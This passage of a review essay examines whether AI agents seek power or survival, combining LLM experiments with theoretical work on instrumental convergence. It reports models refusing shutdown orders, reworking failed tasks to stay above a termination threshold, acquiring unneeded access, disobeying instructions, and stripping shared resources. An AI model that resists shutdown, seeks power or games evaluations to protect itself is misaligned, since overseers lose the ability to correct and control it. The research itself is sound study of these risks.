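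The treasure results are the clearest sign of models putting themselves first, since four models mostly disobeyed an instruction that all but one had always followed on a safe path. But obeying might not have completed the task. The models that always went for the treasure averaged about 7 steps north when there was poison, compared with 13 or 14 on the safe path, so they apparently died on the way. An agent that expected to die before reaching the treasure would have done no worse at the task by staying out of the poison.

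### Power that would help but isn't needed

*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) used a more realistic setting and gave the models definite goals. Seven models administered a Linux computer, with tasks such as configuring a service or creating a user account. The researchers chose tasks that a model could complete with limited access, but where extra access or influence might help. They counted a model as seeking power if it acquired resources, evaded oversight or resisted termination beyond what the task required.

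Each model did ten tasks in a row, and repeated this ten times under each of four conditions, for 2,800 tasks across all the models. In one condition, the instructions warned that the model would be terminated if it passed fewer than 70 percent of its tests. In another, they said that someone would review its work for shortcuts. The third condition included both warnings, and the fourth included neither.

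Another language model judged the records and flagged 51 tasks, or 1.8 percent. Human reviewers rejected 11 of these, leaving 40, or 1.4 percent. The corrected rates for individual models ranged from 0 to 5.56 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, and no other model exceeded 1.54 percent. Gemini often started on the next task in the queue before anyone had assigned it, and the researchers attributed much of this to hallucination.

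There was no sign that the threat of termination made power-seeking more common, as it should have if models sought power in order to survive. The judge found power-seeking in 7 of 700 tasks (1.0 percent) with the threat alone and 14 of 700 (2.0 percent) with neither warning, a drop that may well be chance. The threat did affect one model, Claude Opus 4.6, which often went back to repair tasks it had failed earlier and openly said it was doing so to stay above 70 percent. That is a form of self-protection, though it is also roughly what a model would do to comply with such a warning.

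The judge flagged 8.7 percent of tasks that took 16 to 20 turns, compared with 1.0 percent of those that took five or fewer. Models may resort to extra access when they are stuck, but a longer task also gives them more opportunities to do something unnecessary.

Azarm and colleagues scored refusals to stop as a separate measure. During each run, they told the model to abandon its task because of a security alert, using a code that the model had received at the start. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 60 to 70 percent of these alerts, and GPT-5.2 refused in about 40 percent of runs. Responses from both models expressed suspicion that the message wasn't genuine, so the refusals could reflect either self-protection or caution about an impostor. Sending the same order through a channel that the model had reason to trust would help distinguish between these explanations.

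The low rates are limited evidence. The human reviewers checked only a sample of the tasks that the judge had cleared and assumed the rest were harmless too. The judge caught every case in which the researchers had explicitly told a model to seek power, but those cases were blatant. The researchers had also adjusted the judge to ignore unneeded use of administrator rights where this was standard practice. Each task lasted at most 25 turns, which leaves little time for extra access to become useful.

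### Imitation or instrumental reasoning?

Masumori and Ikegami attribute their results to training on human writing. People write a great deal about hunger, danger and sharing, and a model trained to predict that text may pick up the survival behavior it describes. The other explanation is that a model infers that it will need energy, access or continued operation to achieve its goals. Only this second explanation involves the kind of reasoning that Omohundro and Bostrom described.

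For the Sugarscape-style world, imitation is the better explanation. The agents had no assigned goal that surviving would help them achieve. But their instructions strongly hinted at a role by showing each agent its age in "steps survived" and a list of its descendants, and by requiring it to describe its "thoughts and feelings". A model continuing the story of such a creature would naturally have it look for food. GPT-4o also attacked less when the prompt included the extra sentence about a game, which suggests imitation because the sentence changed neither the rules nor the payoffs. Masumori and Ikegami instead take the drop as a sign of a real survival instinct that a mere game doesn't trigger. But Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked equally often in both versions, and six trials are too few to decide between the two explanations. Alparslan and colleagues' results also fit imitation, since OLMo-3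 gave instrumental answers to a quarter of their prompts before any reinforcement learning.

Better evidence of instrumental reasoning comes from a game where models had scores to improve and time to learn. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, in groups of five. In its harvesting game, apples grow back only while other apples remain nearby, so agents that take everything destroy their own supply. Each group played the same map five times, and the agents kept notes between rounds.

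Every group eventually ate the last apple. Groups of Claude Opus 5.5 kept their orchards going much longer than the others because the agents realised that they should let apples regrow. They did best in the second round and then became less patient. From the third round on, they concluded in almost all of their notes that restraint wasn't worthwhile, as in "eat the good ones before rivals do". When Claude shared an orchard with four other models, it gave up restraint altogether, and the apples ran out as quickly as they did for the other models' groups.

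The agents changed their behaviour after seeing what it earned them, which a fixed habit of copying greedy or generous characters wouldn't explain. Their notes fit the idea that they were responding to these results, although a model's stated reason may not be the actual cause. Taking apples first is a mild way to reduce others' options, and the agents had no means of attacking each other. In a second game, where apples grew only if someone cleaned a river, Claude kept cleaning while two of the other models almost stopped, and Claude earned far less than it did among copies of itself. This may have been generosity, but if nobody else would have cleaned the river, Claude could have lost its own apples too by stopping.

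Experimenters could tell the explanations apart by changing the payoffs and the story independently. The table shows what each explanation predicts for a version of the two-agent energy experiment where the agents have a task to finish.

| Change to the experiment | Simple imitation | Instrumental reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Killing the other agent no longer provides energy | Attacks continue | Attacks stop |
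| Unfamiliar words replace "energy", "die" and "kill", but the rules stay the same | Attacks become rarer | Attacks continue |
| The agent can finish its task only by running out of energy | The agent still tries to survive | The agent lets its energy run out |

The first test resembles Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues' office tasks, in which models took permitted shortcuts somewhat less often when the shortcuts didn't help. Passing this test doesn't rule out imitation, because human text is also full of people who pursue things for good reasons, and a model imitating a sensible person would stop attacking once it became pointless. The second test is more informative because unfamiliar words remove most of the cues to a familiar story, though a capable model might recognise the story from the rules alone.

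Agents trained without text allow a cleaner comparison. In the Gathering game, such agents had no human examples to copy but still learned to remove rivals when apples were scarce. An experimenter could train agents like these and language models in the same world, under the same range of payoffs. If the language models attacked as often when it was useless as when it was useful, while the other agents learned not to attack when it was useless, the difference would probably come from the text the language models were trained on.

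## How far do the theorems apply to agents in these worlds?

The theorems describe ideal agents in simple models, but the agents in the experiments learned by trial and error in much larger worlds. A game like Craftax only partly meets some of the theorems' conditions and clearly fails others.

| Condition | Does Craftax meet it? |
|---|---|
| One set of outcomes contains an exact copy of another | Rarely for complete states, more often for simple features such as items held |
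| Goals are spread evenly over states | No |
| Choices are irreversible | Yes for death, mostly no for wood and ladders |
| The horizon is long | Depends on the discount factor, and episodes end |
| The agent sees everything | No |
| The agent is optimal | No |
| Training is retargetable | Yes between some easy goals, no for the hardest, unknown for most others |

No single theorem needs every row. Turner and Tadepalli, for example, replace the optimal agent with retargetable training.

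### Copies, recipes and second chances

Random events easily prevent one set of outcomes from being an exact copy of another. Suppose a player can step into lava now or one step later, and the only other thing that moves is a cow. At each step, the cow stays put with probability 1/2 and moves left or right with probability 1/4 each. If the player steps in now, there are three possible final scenes, with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. If the player waits, there are five, with probabilities of 1/16, 1/4, 3/8, 1/4 and 1/16. Relabelling the scenes can't turn three into five, so the later death isn't an exact copy of the earlier one, even though the two are equivalent for almost any purpose.

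The cow doesn't matter if goals depend only on what the player holds at the end. Goals in Craftax have to be roughly of this kind, because maps never repeat and, as Matthews and colleagues explain, asking for one particular state would be meaningless. Spreading rewards evenly over states would instead assign them to scenes that the agent will probably never encounter.

When the goals are to hold particular items, we can count how many of them share a step. Crafter has six materials that a player can hold: saplings, wood, stone, coal, iron and diamonds. A player must collect wood for all of these except saplings, because the last four need a pickaxe, which is made with wood. This overlap comes from the recipes. *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes them as a tree of up to eight levels, with wood and the table near the start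 and the diamond at the end. Goals deep in the tree share early steps whether or not the world has any symmetry.

The theorem about which action is optimal also assumes that no other action at the start lets the agent reach either region. Most choices in Craftax violate this assumption, because a player who walks past a tree can chop the next one and a player who ignores a ladder can come back to it.

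Being able to get a resource later also shrinks differences in POWER. Suppose a tree is always within 20 steps, rewards are never negative, and the player loses only time by walking there. A player without wood can always go and get some, so its position is worth at least γ²⁰ times as much as the same position with wood. That is 82 percent at γ = 0.99 and 98 percent at γ = 0.999. So although a longer horizon gives the end states more weight, it also reduces the advantage of having wood now rather than a little later.

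Because death is permanent, the theorems apply more directly to survival than to getting wood or ladders, though people usually discuss all three together.

### Horizon, sight and skill

Reaching the dungeon takes about 500 steps in Zabounidis and colleagues' experiments. If the agent in the two-door world had to pass through 500 states with random rewards before choosing among A, B and C, going right would be optimal 50.2 percent of the time with a discount factor of 0.99, 65.2 percent with 0.999, and 73.8 percent with 0.9999. Many of the experiments used a discount factor of about 0.99, which is too low for the lower floors to much affect what an ideal agent does at the start.

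The theorem about average reward has a different problem, because it assumes an unlimited future and an episode of Crafter lasts at most 10,000 steps. Whoever models the game has to choose what happens after that, and what the theorem implies depends on this choice, even though the game is the same. If every episode leads to the same "game over" state, all policies have the same long-run average reward, so maximizing it gives an agent no reason to survive. If the final scene stays frozen on the screen, each scene is a separate end state, and a living player can still reach far more of them than a dead one.

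The theorems' assumption of full observability clearly fails in these worlds. In Craftax-Classic, 1,323 of the 1,345 numbers the agent receives describe the 63 cells around it, according to *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026). *Unsupervised Hierarchical Skill Discovery* (2026) turns Craftax into a fully observable MDP with simpler dynamics by using a camera that shows the whole map and removing every monster and animal. That version is closer to what the theorems assume, but without zombies to escape or cows to eat, it is a poor place to study survival.

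The agents are also not optimal. After ten billion steps, the agent in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* found a diamond in only 35 percent of episodes. Retargetability is a more realistic condition, and there is some evidence that agents meet it. The goal-conditioned agent goes to a cow or makes a stone pickaxe, depending on which goal it is given. But it never obtained an iron pickaxe, so moving the reward from stone pickaxes to iron ones would not have produced an agent that makes iron ones. Nobody appears to have carried out the full set of swaps that Turner and Tadepalli's theorem requires for wood, ladders or survival.

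### What if the state includes a log of past actions?

A standard way to remove partial observability from a model is to treat everything the agent has seen and done so far as the state. The agent knows its own history, so it now sees the full state. But this approach is open to an objection that a critic once raised with Turner in an online discussion.

Suppose the agent in the two-door world presses one of three buttons after going through a door. In the hub, the buttons lead to A, B and C, and at L they do nothing. If only the final state counts and all four final states are equally likely to be the best, going right is optimal three times in four. If the state also includes a log of the button pressed, L becomes three final states, one for each button, while the right door still leads to three. If all six are equally likely to be the best, going right is optimal only half the time, although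 the doors and buttons work as before.

In a longer game, the log grows with every step. Craftax has 43 actions, so any position leads to 43 different logs after one step and 1,849 after two. This is true even after the player dies, provided the log keeps recording key presses. If each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution and play never ends, every state has the same POWER.

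Goals over whole histories remove the convergence in a similar way. If an agent can care about every action it ever took, then for each goal that favours surviving there is another that favours dying, obtained by swapping the values of two histories. The critic added that a security camera in the room might serve in place of an artificial log, and so would any world detailed enough for someone to work out the past from the present.

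Turner agreed that instrumental convergence disappears for most goals in the enlarged world, but denied that we can infer much from this about which goals to expect. People reward a Pac-Man player for eating dots. They could instead reward it for circling the maze anticlockwise at the start of the level, but that goal is harder to specify in terms of what is on the screen. Turner also disputed the camera example, because a camera stops recording an agent's choices once the agent is destroyed, whereas the log continues.

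If goals can depend on what the agent observes but not on which keys it pressed, the convergence returns. This is because a living player can see many different things by pressing different keys, while a dead player sees the same thing whatever it presses.

This is a good reply for Craftax, where holding a diamond earns the same reward whatever keys the player pressed to get it. But it weakens the claim that "most" goals favour power, because the majority now depends on which goals we admit and how we describe them. In another of Turner's examples, goals can depend only on whether the agent is alive or dead. Half of them then favour death, even in a world where counting individual states would favour survival by 1,000 to 1. Turner expects a preference for simple goals to restore much of the convergence, but hasn't proved it, and being dead is also a very simple goal.

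### Gallow's biases

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow asks how much instrumental convergence remains when agents can care about their whole history. The agent in his model has random desires about every complete way that events could go, including which action it takes. Every possibility is equally desirable on average, and how much the agent wants one is independent of how much it wants another. In a one-off choice, the agent is therefore equally likely to prefer either of any two actions.

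With more actions, or with later choices to come, some biases appear. One is towards actions that leave less to chance. If desires follow a normal distribution, the spread of an action's expected value is proportional to

√(p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …)

where the p's are the probabilities of its possible outcomes. A certain outcome gives 1, and an even chance of two outcomes gives about 0.71. A wider spread makes an action more likely to be the best available, and also more likely to be the worst. Given one certain action and two coin tosses with separate outcomes, the agent would choose the certain one about 37 percent of the time and each coin toss about 32 percent.

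Gallow also finds a bias towards keeping one's desires. Suppose an agent can either keep its desires and then choose between a and b, or adopt new desires that will make it choose a. Two of the three possible histories involve keeping its desires, so if each history is equally likely to be the best, the agent keeps them two times in three.

The bias closest to power-seeking is a bias towards having more choices later. For example, an agent might be able to take today's prize and end the game, or wait for the next one. With five prizes and no penalty for waiting, taking the first prize is best only one time in five.

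A bias towards having more choices can lead an agent to risk its survival. Gallow imagines an agent that can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. Because playing leads to more possible choices, the agent is likely to start by playing. Taking a ladder into a dungeon involves a similar trade-off, since the agent can do more below but can also die in more ways.

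The bias towards leaving less to chance also doesn't mean that the agent is likely to take any particular action. Gallow proves that in a one-off choice among three actions, the agent takes each with a probability of at least 25 percent, so no action can have a probability above 50 percent. Gallow compares this to people's fondness for round numbers. Someone picking a number up to a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is still very unlikely to pick either.

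A critic objected that these models contain no actions like gathering resources, and that one-off choices are irrelevant to a thesis about preparing for the future. Gallow answered that the aim was to prove results about every decision, not a particular one, and that the later results cover sequences of choices.

Turner's point about realistic goals is a better objection. Under Gallow's random desires, how much an agent wants a diamond after chopping a tree by the lake is independent of how much it wants one after chopping a tree by the cave. An agent whose goal is to hold a diamond values the two about equally, and both histories include chopping wood. Gallow's results are a fair guide if we know nothing about an agent's desires, but they underestimate convergence among goals that depend on a few kinds of item and not on how the player got them.

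### Tarsney's ranking and its gaps

Tarsney lets different paths lead to the same outcome, as in a game where every route to a diamond counts equally. He calls a probability distribution over final outcomes a lottery, and identifies an agent's power with the set of lotteries it can bring about. An agent that can only toss a coin between two outcomes has one lottery available, while an agent that can choose either outcome, or mix them in any proportion, has infinitely many.

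Tarsney compares these sets in four ways. The table describes a choice between positions X and Y by an agent with randomly generated goals.

| How the lotteries compare | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| X offers all of Y's lotteries and more | More likely to choose X |
| All of Y's lotteries lie strictly inside X's set, so X allows a small change from each in any direction | Almost certain to choose X |
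| X offers a relabelled copy of Y's lotteries and more | At least as likely to choose X |
| A relabelled copy of Y's lotteries lies strictly inside X's set | More likely to choose X |

Survival roughly fits the first row. A living agent can choose to do nothing and so, with some idealisation, get the same lottery that death would have given it. Free information also fits, since an agent can always ignore what it learns. Tarsney places all-purpose resources such as money and energy in the second row because they may help with any goal, though he says this is quite an idealisation.

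Gallow regards results like this as uninteresting, because an ability can never do harm if acquiring it has no downside. Birthday candles would be useful in the same sense, but nobody expects advanced AI to stockpile them. Tarsney replies that his results also show that agents may seek power even when acquiring it has a downside. Suppose an agent values a strong position at 0.8, a weak one at 0.7 and a disaster at 0. It should try for the strong position instead of accepting the weak one if the attempt has less than a 12.5 percent chance of ending in disaster.

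The ranking breaks down because collecting resources takes time. A player who was simply given wood could ignore it and lose almost nothing. But while a player chops wood, night may fall or a cow may wander off. Chopping therefore makes some lotteries available and others unavailable, so the set of lotteries a player can reach by chopping neither contains nor is contained in the set they can reach by not chopping.

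A cleverer definition can't remove every gap, as Tarsney proves with a choice between two kinds of power. With four possible outcomes, the choice is between:

1. Ruling out one outcome, which leaves a one in three chance of each of the others.
2. Boosting one outcome to a probability of 1/2, which leaves each of the others at 1/6.

An agent that is easy to please values three outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0. It gets 1 by ruling out the bad outcome and only 5/6 by boosting a good one. An agent that is hard to please values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0. It gets 1/3 by ruling out a bad outcome and 1/2 by boosting the good one. Rearranging either agent's values among the outcomes doesn't change which option it prefers. So whichever option a definition of power ranks higher, some kind of agent with no bias towards any particular outcome will usually choose the other.

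In a game, armour might rule out the worst outcome, and a better pickaxe might improve the best one. Which counts as more power depends on whether the player mainly wants to avoid one disaster or to win one prize.

The gap matters less when we know something about the agent's goals. An experimenter with a list of 136 goals can count how many of them each option would serve, without a general definition of power. The gap also matters less when an agent has a chance to gain near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. With that power, the agent could both avoid disaster and get what it wants, so gaining it would serve nearly every goal unless the agent had to give up a great deal to get it or already expected to do well without it. No trained Craftax agent is close to having such power. The goal-conditioned agent never reached the second dungeon level,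 and much of what happens to it depends on the map and the monsters.

### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad accepts much less of the argument than Tarsney does. The POWER theorems are mainly evidence for the first of Thorstad's three claims, that some means would help with many goals. The second claim is that many agents would pursue those means, and to support it we also need to know what else an agent values. The third is that many would pursue them to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, and for that we need to know how much an agent would sacrifice as well.

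Thorstad also objects that the theorems prove the wrong thing. Avoiding shutdown explains why people might fail to stop an agent that was already trying to disempower them, but not why the agent would be trying to. An agent that wants to save the whales or drink green tea also benefits from POWER in Turner and colleagues' sense, because POWER makes it better able to do so.

Other philosophers accept part of this. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne agree that an AI could want power without wanting it enough to seek human extinction, and compare it to a state that seeks power but doesn't destroy all its competitors. Tarsney points out that one agent's power need not reduce anyone else's. If friends ordering pizza would all accept any topping one of them suggested, each has absolute power over the order. He expects conflict when agents want different things and won't defer to each other.

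Thorstad also doubts that training will produce the extreme goals that the third claim needs. He mentions the agents that collected useless keys, then reports asking GPT-4o whether it would collect keys without opening chests. It said no and explained that the game rewards opened chests. This is weak evidence, because a model can answer correctly about a game and still play it badly. The language models in the orchard game, for example, understood that they should let apples regrow and still ate them all.

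Tarsney gives the best reply to Thorstad, in a paper that partly answers an earlier version of Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show*. Thorstad says he wouldn't rob a bank, because he values other people and the rule of law. Tarsney argues that if we are truly ignorant of an agent's values, it is as likely to be drawn to power for its own sake as to be averse to it. These possibilities roughly cancel out, so the agent could still be more likely than not to choose the option that gives it more power. He adds that even a 50 percent chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about.

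They disagree mainly about how little we know about the values a trained agent will end up with. Thorstad thinks that an intelligent agent with reasonable training could not easily have ended up with just any values, which seems right for a system that has learned from a vast amount of human writing. A network trained from scratch in Craftax has no such background. But a single-player game like Craftax has nobody to disempower, so it can provide evidence about whether agents pursue useful means, but not about how much they would harm people in the process.

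### Must a rational agent keep its goal?

Omohundro and Bostrom both list goal preservation as a convergent instrumental goal. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require it. Instrumental rationality here means taking suitable means to one's ends, not choosing those ends well.

In a simplified version of an example from Southan and colleagues, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose this goal overnight. She paints all day and doesn't press it. The next day she no longer wants a blue wall, so she stops. According to Southan and colleagues, she never fails to take a necessary means to a goal she has at the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* describes a common view on which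 someone who isn't taking the means to an end can become coherent again by dropping the end.

A critic in a discussion of the paper replied that Marian makes her mistake on the first day. When she decides not to press the button, she still wants a blue wall, and she can't get one without keeping that goal. Southan answered that Marian could foresee the unfinished wall and regard it as irrelevant, because by then a blue wall won't be her goal.

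The dispute depends on which sum the agent is trying to increase:

V₀(s₀) + V₀(s₁) + V₀(s₂) + …

V₀(s₀) + V₁(s₁) + V₂(s₂) + …

Here sₜ is the state of the world at time t, and Vₜ measures its value according to the agent's goal at that time. The first sum uses today's goal to value the whole future, so Marian should press the button. The second values each moment by the goal she has at that moment, so she might do well to lose her goal, and even better to adopt one that is very easy to satisfy. The critic argued that useful AI systems will probably resemble the first kind of agent, as people do. Southan found this plausible, but pointed out that it is an assumption about such agents and doesn't follow from instrumental rationality alone.

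The POWER theorems use the first kind of sum, since the same reward function applies to every state. They also concern worlds where the agent can't change that function. A player in Craftax can't change its goal, so the timing problem doesn't affect the arguments about wood, ladders and survival.

### Wood, ladders and survival

Crafter's recipes support a firmer prediction about wood than any of the theorems do. For any goal that needs a pickaxe and is worth the time and danger, an ideal agent will gather at least as much wood as the recipes require. The theorems don't specify how much more it should carry. They also can't be used to predict when a trained agent will start gathering, which depends on how reliably it can complete the later steps.

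The value of a ladder depends on how deep the agent's goals are. Craftax has eight floors below the surface, so an agent has to take the first ladder to reach any of them, the fourth to reach the lowest five, and the last to reach only the lowest. An ideal agent with a goal on the fifth floor will go down, but one that wants a drink from a lake on the surface doesn't need to. The theorems add little here, because an agent that stays on the surface can still go down later. They also don't explain why the goal-conditioned agent so rarely reached a ladder even when that was its goal, since it failed because it lacked the skill.

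The theorems apply best to survival, because death permanently rules out everything else an agent could do. They support the prediction that a patient and capable agent will avoid dying under most goals that depend on what happens later in the game, but an experimenter may have picked one of the exceptions. In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, the agent walked into lava in 78.0 percent of the episodes in which it had found a diamond. By then it had usually earned nearly all the points available, and it would have lost points by starving but not by walking into lava. A quick death may therefore have been close to the best policy for that reward function.
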